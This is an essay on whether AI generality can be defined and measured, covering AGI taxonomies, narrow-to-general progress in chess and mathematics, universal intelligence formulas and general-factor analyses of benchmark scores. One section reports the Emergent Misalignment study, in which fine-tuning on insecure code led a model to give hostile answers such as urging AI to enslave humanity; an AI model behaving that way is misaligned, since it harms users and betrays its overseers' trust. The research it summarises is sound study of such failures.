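Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at G.1 for generality, a Waymo self-driving taxi at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. This separates the taxi from AlphaGo, which Levels of AGI does not do. They also rate autonomy, a system's effect on its environment and the complexity of its goals. The taxi is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but rates higher on all three, a difference that a single scale of "advanced" AI would have hidden.

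But the extra levels also add boundaries that can be disputed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat driving as one domain containing several tasks, but someone who counted reading signs, predicting what pedestrians will do and planning a route as separate domains could argue for G.3. G.3 is also very wide, running from a handful of domains to just under half of all human ones. It includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, and a version of Claude that could operate a computer. G.4 requires a majority of human cognitive domains, but the scale doesn't list those domains, so nobody can say for certain whether a system has reached it.

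*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) adds a column called "Broad" to the Levels of AGI grid, between narrow and general, for diverse and complex tasks across several domains. The column mainly contains "specialised generalists", systems that reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults in at least one domain and at least match an unskilled person in a wide range of others. Zhang and colleagues thought some medical language models were close to this at the time.

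The category describes something real, because a model with one outstanding skill and passable ability elsewhere fits badly in either of the original columns. Zhang and colleagues also put numbers on breadth, which Levels of AGI does not. A specialised generalist reaches its second stage when it is competent in about 20% of typical tasks, and its third when it can handle about 90%. But they take the 20% from the 80/20 rule, the rule of thumb that a small share of causes produces most of the effects, and they offer no evidence that a fifth of skills covers four-fifths of everyday situations.

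They also use "broad" in a second sense. Their history of the field defines "Artificial Broad Intelligence" by a learning method, as the stage at which models learn from large amounts of data that people have not labelled. By that definition, language models belong to the broad stage, or somewhere between it and AGI. But the same paper keeps ChatGPT in the general column of the grid, as Emerging AGI.

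The monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, by Boris Kriuk, proposes a stage between narrow and general AI that is defined entirely by how a system learns. Kriuk measures it by the number of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose for a system instead of letting it work them out from data. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. The fewer of these settings a system needs to perform competitively across diverse tasks, the more adaptive it is. Kriuk also counts the choice of a prompt template for a language model as a hyperparameter, so he considers today's models a triumph in the range of tasks they cover but still heavily dependent on people.

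Kriuk is right that the labels "narrow" and "general" leave out how much human work goes into each new task. The original General Problem Solver, for example, needed a programmer to structure every problem. But Kriuk's category of systems without hyperparameters can't sort real systems, because, as Kriuk says, no such system exists. Hyperparameter counts would also be hard to compare across systems, because a designer can lower the count by fixing an adjustable setting without making the system more adaptable. Requiring good performance on diverse tasks would catch the worst cases, but that again needs a list of tasks.

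### Clear cases with vague borders

A defender of the distinction can reply that none of this matters much, because most useful words have vague borders. No exact height makes a person tall, but a basketball centre is tall and a toddler isn't. Similarly, Stockfish is narrow and ChatGPT is much more general, whatever we decide about AlphaFold 3.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives a more developed version of this defence by comparing general intelligence to a biological species. Members of a species share many traits but not all, and hybrids blur the boundaries between species. The category is still useful because reproduction and common ancestry keep the traits together, so a biologist who knows a few facts about an animal can predict many others. Reynolds thinks general intelligence is a cluster of this kind, in which membership is a matter of degree.

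The comparison depends on the abilities being linked. People who reason well are also likely to have a good working memory. If abilities were less closely linked in AI systems, we could infer much less about what else a system could do from knowing that it was "general". Reynolds accepts that stability should be tested, and would check whether a system's abilities survive delays and the removal of outside aids.

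Chilson and Schwitzgebel oppose the distinction between narrow and general AI, which makes their concession to it useful evidence in its favour. They want to drop the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, and they hold that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". In their view, people are narrow too, since we can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Even so, they concede that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric.

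So the defence preserves the ordinary use of the words. An engineer who says that a hospital needs a narrow tool for reading X-rays and not a general assistant is being clear. The defence also preserves some comparisons. If one model can do everything another can, to the same standard, and other things as well, it is more general however the tasks are weighted.

In many comparisons, neither system is better at every task. Stockfish plays chess far better than a typical chatbot, so if the standard is superhuman performance, the chatbot can't do everything Stockfish can. We call the chatbot more general because we think its other abilities together outweigh chess, and few people would disagree. But if one leading language model is better at mathematics and another at following a long conversation, which one counts as more general may depend on how much weight we give each ability.

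The vagueness of "tall" is also harmless because height can be measured. Two people who disagree about whether a man is tall can measure him at 181 centimetres and see that they disagree only about the word. We can also say how much a child has grown without deciding when the child became tall. Generality has no agreed unit of measurement yet. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt it ever will, because for every formula that combines a system's abilities into one number, they expect another, about as plausible, to give a very different result.

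## Does progress on narrow tasks lead to general ability?

Generality has no agreed unit of measurement, so people often judge progress toward general AI by successes on single tasks. When a program beats a champion or proves a theorem, they conclude that the field is closer to a general machine. Whether they are right depends on how success at one task relates to ability at others.

### The first-step fallacy

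One view is that narrow and general AI lie on a continuum, so every success is progress toward general AI. Herbert Simon held an early version of this view. In 1957 he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in the foreseeable future they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus objects that calling something a first step assumes that later steps will reach the goal, when early progress doesn't guarantee this. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the claims of AI researchers to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. The monkey does get a few metres closer, but it can't reach the moon by getting better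 at climbing.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI, the first of which is that progress on narrow tasks is progress toward general intelligence. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, all of which people had described as steps toward general AI. Another fallacy, that tasks hard for people are also hard for machines, helps explain the appeal of such claims. People find chess hard and walking down a crowded pavement easy, so a machine that plays chess well seems to have the difficult part behind it, although machines have often found walking harder. Mitchell also points out that a system can score well on a test by learning statistical patterns, known as shortcuts, that fail elsewhere. Dreyfus expected the main obstacle to be common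 sense.

The modest version of the argument is that a narrow success does not by itself show that general AI is closer. Later progress can't refute this, because a conclusion can turn out true even if the evidence for it was poor. Dreyfus also made the much stronger claim that there is no reason to think the field is making progress toward AI at all. If he is right, programs should keep getting better at their own tasks without becoming able to do others, whereas on the continuum view, improvement on one task should bring some improvement on tasks that nobody worked on.

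### Chess programs stayed chess programs

Chess fits Dreyfus's prediction well. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) traces how the programs improved. Deep Blue judged positions with a complex formula that its designers wrote by hand. AlphaZero needed no such formula because it learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Stockfish's developers then replaced their handwritten formula with a neural network, and newer engines such as Leela Chess Zero use a transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

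After decades of progress, a chess engine still only picks moves and estimates who is winning. Bhaskar and colleagues call engines "silent experts" because they cannot explain their choices in words. Getting better at chess did not give them even the related skill of talking about it.

The methods spread much further than the programs. DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's self-play to mathematical proof. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which was later used in chess, in 2017 to translate between languages. Translation looked like an ordinary narrow task, but the transformer proved useful for a wide range of other tasks. Its translation scores were only modestly better than those of the previous best systems. A narrow success can therefore be a first step toward general ability if its method works on other tasks, but the score doesn't show whether it will.

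### How one task became many

Language models are the hardest case to reconcile with the strong version of the fallacy argument, because training them on one task, predicting text, made them able to do many others.

For each piece of text, the training procedure penalizes the model by −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is 3 if p is 1/8 and 1 if p is 1/2. Training lowers the average penalty over a very large collection of text.

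Learning spelling and common phrases lowers the penalty at first, but lowering it further soon requires other abilities. A model can better predict what follows "The capital of Peru is" if it has stored some geography. It can better predict what follows "4,817 + 2,596 =" if it can add, since it can't have seen every possible sum. Some web pages give a paragraph in French and then in English, and a model that can translate will predict the English much more easily. Because the collection contains so many passages like these, training favours many abilities at once, without anyone having to list them.

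A user can draw on a model's ability by writing text that the answer would naturally follow. Developers also train models to follow requests, and more recently they have had models attempt mathematics and programming problems and reinforced the attempts that led to correct answers. None of this guarantees any particular ability, and a skill that rarely shows up in text may develop poorly.

A language model's breadth comes more from its training text than from its training objective. Bhaskar and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers trained to predict the next item in chess data became capable chess players. Those models have the same form of objective as a chatbot but lack its range. A definition of "narrow" based on the training objective would have to put both kinds of model in the same class.

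Predicting all kinds of text does seem to be many tasks under one description, but the number of tasks then depends on how finely we divide the objective, the same difficulty that AlphaFold 3 raised. Counting it as many tasks also wouldn't have helped anyone foresee what happened, because a phone's next-word suggestion feature had much the same objective as GPT-3 and was a narrow tool by any standard.

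Later models have weakened Mitchell's GPT-3 example. GPT-3's successors came from the same kind of training on a larger scale, with further stages added, and they can do far more, so those who called GPT-3 a step toward broader ability were right. Her modest point still holds, because researchers in 2021 disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough, and GPT-3 did not provide enough evidence to decide. But Dreyfus's strong claim fails if "progress toward AI" means progress in what machines can do.

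This gives little support to the simple continuum view, though. GPT-3 did not come from a series of better chess programs, and it was never a narrow success like Deep Blue. It could already attempt translation, arithmetic and essays, mostly not very well, and later models improved on that breadth.

### Mathematics moves to general models

In 2024 the leading systems in competition mathematics were specialized. Google DeepMind tested two of them on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for secondary-school students. AlphaProof used a method based on AlphaZero's to search for proofs, treating steps of a proof somewhat like moves in a game, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages, such as Lean, in which a computer can check a proof. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored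 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, but took up to three days on a problem.

A year later an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six new problems in ordinary language, without tools and within the contestants' time limits. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Alexander Wei, one of the model's developers, said the team had not relied on "narrow, task-specific methodology". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), his colleague Jerry Tworek described the work specific to the olympiad as "very little", though he did not claim there was none.

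Google DeepMind reached the same score that year with a version of Gemini, its general language model. The company had given this version extra training on theorem-proving data, access to a collection of good solutions, and some hints about how to approach olympiad problems. Harmonic's Aristotle, a specialised system that wrote its proofs in Lean, also solved five problems. Within a year, general models had therefore matched specialised systems, at least on this contest, but had not surpassed them.

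OpenAI made its most explicit claim of generality in May 2026, when one of its models disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface, and conjectured that this number can grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as n to the power 1 + δ, for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) says that the model is a general-purpose reasoning model, and that the company neither trained it specifically for mathematics nor built special software around it to search for proofs.

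The company was less explicit about its later results. In September an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the successful group was about 10,000 copies of the model working at once, able to run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI describes the model as far more capable than GPT-6 Astra, with unprecedented results on benchmarks "including mathematics", but does not call it general-purpose. The model probably is general-purpose, given that wording and the way the copies worked, but OpenAI did not publish its results on the other benchmarks.

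The same internal model produced the results that OpenAI released on 6 October. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, so most needed far less than the September effort. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results, covering most broad areas of mathematics, from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had posed. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions. Only 78 were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find exceptions. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* added results in complexity theory and quantum field theory.

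The record in mathematics is quite different from that in chess. Developers made general models much better at mathematics, rather than broadening the specialised systems of 2024 until they became general. However, outsiders can't inspect the training data for these models, and a company that sells general models has a reason to emphasise that its successes came from a general model.

### Where specialists still lead

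General models have not overtaken specialized ones in every field. In August 2026 Google DeepMind released the code and weights of its WeatherNext Cyclones model, which predicts the path, strength and wind structure of tropical storms. It learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 past storms. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that previously took about a decade.

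WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both a storm's path and its strength, whereas forecasters used to rely on coarse global models for the path and detailed local models for the strength. This makes it broader than those models, but it can't do anything outside meteorology, and better storm forecasts are no reason to expect that it will.

Google DeepMind compared WeatherNext only with other weather models, so the size of its lead over a general language model is unknown. A language model that can run programs could download WeatherNext and use it, since the weights are public. The combined system would forecast storms as well as WeatherNext does, even if the language model had learned no meteorology.

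Chess ratings allow a direct comparison between language models and specialized chess systems. Bhaskar and colleagues had several language models play 32 games each against chess engines and estimated the models' ratings on the scale of the website Lichess. They also tested their own system, QUEEN, which joins a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero. The rating for that network alone comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), which reports on Bhaskar and colleagues' paper.

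| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

A player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game. The Leela network is 786 rating points above Gemini, so it should score about 99 points in 100 games. Full engines, which also search ahead, are stronger still. The tests did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which may have narrowed the gap.

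The general models fall short mainly on consistency. Gemini made a serious mistake in 11% of 1,000 positions from human games, choosing a move that lowered its expected chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. At that rate, it would make four or five such mistakes in a 40-move game. QUEEN's rate was 2.9%.

QUEEN owes much of its strength to the specialist Leela network inside it. Novaknown compares QUEEN's rating of 2697 with the 514 of a version without the network, which lost all its games. This exaggerates the difference, because Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network at an early stage of training, when the complete system was rated only 1782. The gap between 1782 and 514 is still large. QUEEN is also better at playing chess than at explaining it. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations from 1 to 5 for their use of chess concepts and gave QUEEN 2.76 and itself 3.61, though its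 grading may be biased in its own favor.

### Broad effects of narrow training

Training a general model on a narrow task can change its behaviour well beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for instance recommending that AI enslave humanity, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, even in a model with only half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI linked the effect to internal patterns associated with villainous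 characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to undo it. These experiments show that behaviours that look unrelated can depend on the same internal patterns in a general model, so that changing one changes the others. But the narrow training changed the models' character without giving them new abilities, and the models were already general before it began.

### When a narrow success is evidence of general progress

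Success on one task is evidence of general progress if the system also improves at tasks its developers did not work on. Suppose a company trains a general model further on mathematics and its score on a mathematics test rises from 60 to 85. The company could then give the old and new versions the same questions in law, medicine and travel planning, which the additional training did not cover. If those scores also rise, the gain in mathematics is part of a broader improvement. If they stay the same, the model has improved only at mathematics, and if they fall, it has become more specialised.

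OpenAI argues that its progress in mathematics should carry over to biology, engineering and medicine, because those fields also benefit from keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant ideas. This is plausible. The proof about Erdős's problem connected distant areas of mathematics, using algebraic number theory to answer a question about points on a flat surface. But a mathematician can check a proof line by line, whereas a doctor may wait years to learn whether an idea about a disease was right. The mathematics results alone can't show how well the ability transfers to fields where ideas are harder to check, and OpenAI didn't publish a before-and-after comparison on other subjects alongside them.

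Inferring that a system can solve easy problems because it can solve hard ones is even riskier. The inference is usually safe for people, but *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that some AI systems perform better on complex problems than on simple ones.

A new method can also be evidence of progress toward general ability, even if the first system built with it is narrow, provided that people can apply it to other tasks without redesigning most of it. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the method they used to build QUEEN could work in robotics and computer use. So far they have tested it only on chess, where they already had a strong expert network, an engine to catch mistakes and a huge supply of recorded games. A successful robot built the same way would strengthen the case that QUEEN was a step toward general ability.

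General models' progress in chess is harder to interpret. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated the best language model's rating at about 758, far below Gemini's 2201 less than a year later. The two studies used different scales, so the exact gain is uncertain, but it is clearly large. The gain is good evidence that the models' general reasoning improved if Google and OpenAI did nothing special for chess, but it may be just another narrow success if they added chess games or puzzles to the training.

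## Is there a general ability to measure?

Checking whether a gain on one task carries over to others makes sense only if systems have some general ability that can improve. In late 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, denied on a podcast that such an ability exists. He said that "general intelligence" is just a name for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only looks general to us. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

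LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They object that people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the best example of it. They think evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, such as moving around and recognising what we see, and left us bad at much else. On their view, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. A programmer can quite easily write a program that beats him.

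Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Hassabis's main argument was that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that this is true of brains. They add that even if it is, people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

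Both sides could be right, since one describes what a system could learn without limits and the other describes what it can do within them. But neither sense of "general" is much use for measuring progress. A home computer from 1985 with unlimited extra memory and time could run the training program of a modern language model, and so could learn whatever that model learns. A standard that the 1985 computer already meets can't measure progress since then. At the other extreme, if a general system must be good at every possible task, no system will ever be general.

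### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their argument on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally, so a method that beats another on some problems must do worse on others.

A small version for prediction can be checked by hand. Suppose someone sees the first three symbols of a sequence, each a 0 or a 1, and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences. One method predicts that the third symbol will repeat, and another predicts that it will change. For each of the eight possible beginnings, one sequence ends in 0 and one in 1, so these two methods, like any other, are right for exactly 8 of the 16 sequences.

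The tie depends on counting all 16 sequences equally. If the symbols record whether it rained on four successive days, 0000 and 1111 will turn up more often than 0101, because wet days tend to come together, so the method that predicts no change will do better. Most tasks people care about have regularities of this kind, and a method that exploits common ones can do well on many tasks. It would do badly on patternless problems, which nobody needs it to solve.

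So the theorem does not rule out a system that is good at everything people want done. Goldfeder and colleagues use it mainly against definitions that cover literally anything computable. They reject human-based definitions, such as matching a well-educated adult, because these aren't really general. This objection is about the word, but they think the word matters because it names a whole field's goal. They would replace AGI with a goal based on how quickly a system adapts to useful new tasks. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning.

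Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing, so a specialist will usually win. They think it highly unlikely that one AI will beat the specialists at both folding proteins and folding laundry. But this reasoning holds only if work on one task does nothing for the others, and some learning does carry over, as when a child who learns to read can then read many different books.

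Training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure, and can hurt when they compete for the model's capacity. Researchers have to test which effect is larger in a given field, and so far the answer varies. General models matched specialised provers at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, but in chess, specialised engines remain far ahead.

### Universal intelligence

If tasks can't all count equally, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a formula for this. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

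One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change its guess. They wanted the measure to reward this flexibility, which they illustrate by contrasting Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

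For the range of environments, Legg and Hutter take every environment that a computer program could produce. They leave out the rest because no computer could run a test in them, and because most of them would have little structure for an agent to learn. The score of an agent π is then a sum over all the computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one with ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains the weighting as a way to encourage agents to follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. The weighting also avoids the no free lunch theorem,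 because patterned environments count for more than patternless ones and a method that looks for simple patterns will score higher.

The same paper concedes that the measure is only a theoretical definition and can't evaluate real agents directly. Nobody can add up infinitely many scores, and no program can work out K in every case. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that testers could apply the formula to a smaller class of environments, such as games.

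A practical approximation would still need weights, and the weights can decide which system scores higher. Suppose a specialist scores 1, 0.2 and 0 in three environments, and a generalist scores 0.5 in each. If the environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The specialist's total is then 1 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/8 = 0.55, and the generalist's is half of 7/8, or 0.4375. If the complexities are 3, 2 and 1 bits instead, the specialist's total falls to 0.175 and the generalist's stays the same.

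| System | Scores | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.55 | 0.175 |
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

The specialist wins in one column and loses badly in the other, although neither system has changed.

Legg and Hutter's formula bases its weights on the complexity of the environments, so users don't set them directly. They still influence the weights by choosing a programming language, because an environment's complexity depends on the length of the shortest program for it. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the shortest program for a chess environment is a single word, while in another it might take pages. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to pick a reference machine, the theory's term for the device that runs the programs.

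The choice of reference machine hardly matters for some purposes, such as prediction. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. A predictor based on complexity will therefore make at most a fixed number of extra mistakes, however long it runs. In the intelligence formula, however, complexity is an exponent, so a change of ten bits, little more than one typed character of code, multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

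Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the same button, there is an environment that gives normal rewards as long as the agent obeys the rule and no reward after its first deviation. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it outweighs all the others put together, so an agent that always presses the button can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Hutter had invented AIXI and helped to define the measure, and he and Leike concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

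Excluding such contrived machines, as a defender might propose, would not fix the formula, since two everyday programming languages can easily differ by more than a few characters in how they describe the same task. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers ways to exclude them. One is to accept only machines with a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine, which is the original problem again.

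Simplicity may also be the wrong basis for the weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which would have to learn that crashes are bad. A passenger cares about how the car performs on roads, even if roads take many bits to describe.

### Capability and generality as two numbers

In 2021 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed another approach, which measures a system's capability separately from its generality. Both are calculated from a graph of the system's success rate at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under the graph, so it rises with every additional success. Generality is high when the graph drops steeply, meaning that the system solves nearly everything up to a certain difficulty and almost nothing beyond it.

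Suppose two systems attempt forty tasks, ten at each of four levels of difficulty. System C solves all ten at the two easiest levels and none at the others. System D solves five at every level. Both solve twenty, so they have the same capability, but C is more general. A third system that solved only the ten easiest tasks would be half as capable as C and just as general. Under this metric, a system can therefore be weak but general, much as a seven-year-old can do a little of almost everything, and failing tasks that are too hard for it doesn't lower its generality score.

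This measure is a clear improvement on an average, which would give C and D the same score. It also captures the complaint that language models succeed at hard tasks but fail at easy ones, because that pattern lowers generality.

The result depends on how the testers measure difficulty. If they rank tasks by how many people fail them, a language model may look like System D. But if they rank tasks by how many AI systems fail them, and the twenty tasks D solves are the easiest by that measure, D's record becomes ten, ten, zero and zero, which makes it as general as C. The result also depends on which tasks the testers choose, so Stockfish could have almost perfect generality on a set of chess puzzles.

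### One factor in the scores

Psychologists have approached the question by testing many people and looking for patterns in the scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between such tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the scores rise and fall exactly together. Factor analysis is a way of finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for correlations like these. In people, the largest factor, called *g* for general intelligence, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

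Researchers can do the same with AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac used models from a public leaderboard in March 2024. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a much larger sample from the same source and 19 short tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores mostly from developers' own reports. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, both used data from Artificial Analysis, which publishes scores for models from many developers. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed its own database in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

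| Study | Models | Tests | Variation the main factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Kearns's, for example, is a share of the variation that the tests have in common, while Zhu's is a share of all the variation. Zhu also counts a model more than once if it has several settings for how long to reason, although the 96 entries come from 89 distinct models. But in all the studies, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. The subject of the benchmark makes little difference. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between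 benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

Most of these figures are higher than the 40 to 50% for people, but this doesn't make AI systems more general than people. A correlation describes how systems differ from one another, so systems with very uneven abilities can still produce a perfect correlation. Suppose three models score 80, 88 and 96 on language and 10, 14 and 18 on finding their way through a building. Each gain of eight points in language comes with a gain of four in navigation, so the correlation is 1 and a single factor accounts for all the variation, even though all three models score poorly on navigation.

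Ilić and Gignac note that most people use "AGI" to mean a level of ability, whereas psychologists find the general factor in people at every level. They therefore speak of "artificial general ability" and leave open whether the models have intelligence or only learned achievement.

### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. The difference matters for forecasts because progress in mathematics and coding would spread to fields that nobody had worked on in the deep world, while in the contingent world developers would have to work on each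 field separately.

The simplest explanation for much of the correlation is that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Any sample that mixes them will therefore show a strong general factor. The same would happen if psychologists gave reading and arithmetic tests to children aged five to fifteen, because the older ones would do better at both. Researchers can correct for this by estimating how a typical score rises with release date and analysing only how far each model is above or below that trend.

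Krakauer made this correction, and the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data from July 2026, the factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is so large that the true drop could be zero. One general factor remained in both studies. Of two models released at about the same time, the one that is better at science questions will usually be better at coding too. Zhu points out that the correction may go too far, because the trend it removes includes real progress.

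Another possible explanation for the general factor is model size. Kearns argues that the factor largely reflects the number of weights in a model, because larger models do better on most tasks. When he adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but leaves most of it unexplained.

Kearns also built a statistical model that takes size into account. In it, the dominant factor split into two of similar importance, explaining 41% and 36% of the common variation, and a smaller third one. He concludes that the single general factor was an illusion, but his own results weaken this conclusion. The new model also related ability to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, and when he made only that change and left size out, the factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Since the curve alone was enough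 to split the dominant factor, the split is not good evidence that size produced the general factor.

The benchmarks may also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a limitation of current testing, since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. Almost all of them are written questions or computer tasks. Results from ten such tests could agree closely and still reveal little about other abilities.

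### Signs of more than one ability

If developers are increasingly specialising their models, the general factor should weaken over time. Krakauer believes this has happened. The main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers pursuing different designs after a period when they all simply built larger models. But each figure is based on only seven models. A further drop, to 64%, is based on four models and a different set of tests, and Krakauer's statistical checks did not confirm a second factor in any period. Zhu's later and larger sample also has a single dominant factor.

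Epoch AI also found a second pattern, which was only borderline significant. Models at one end were good at operating a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranked were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the pattern "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at agentic coding, in which the model works through a programming job on its own, and this had not made the models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI reads this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

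Zhu looked for a separate ability in four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as GDPval. After the correction for release date, these did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then predicted each model's score on one of them from its scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the prediction methods that worked best, but with another family of methods the simple average did better. So someone choosing between models loses fairly little by using a single overall score, although the separate scores probably add some information.

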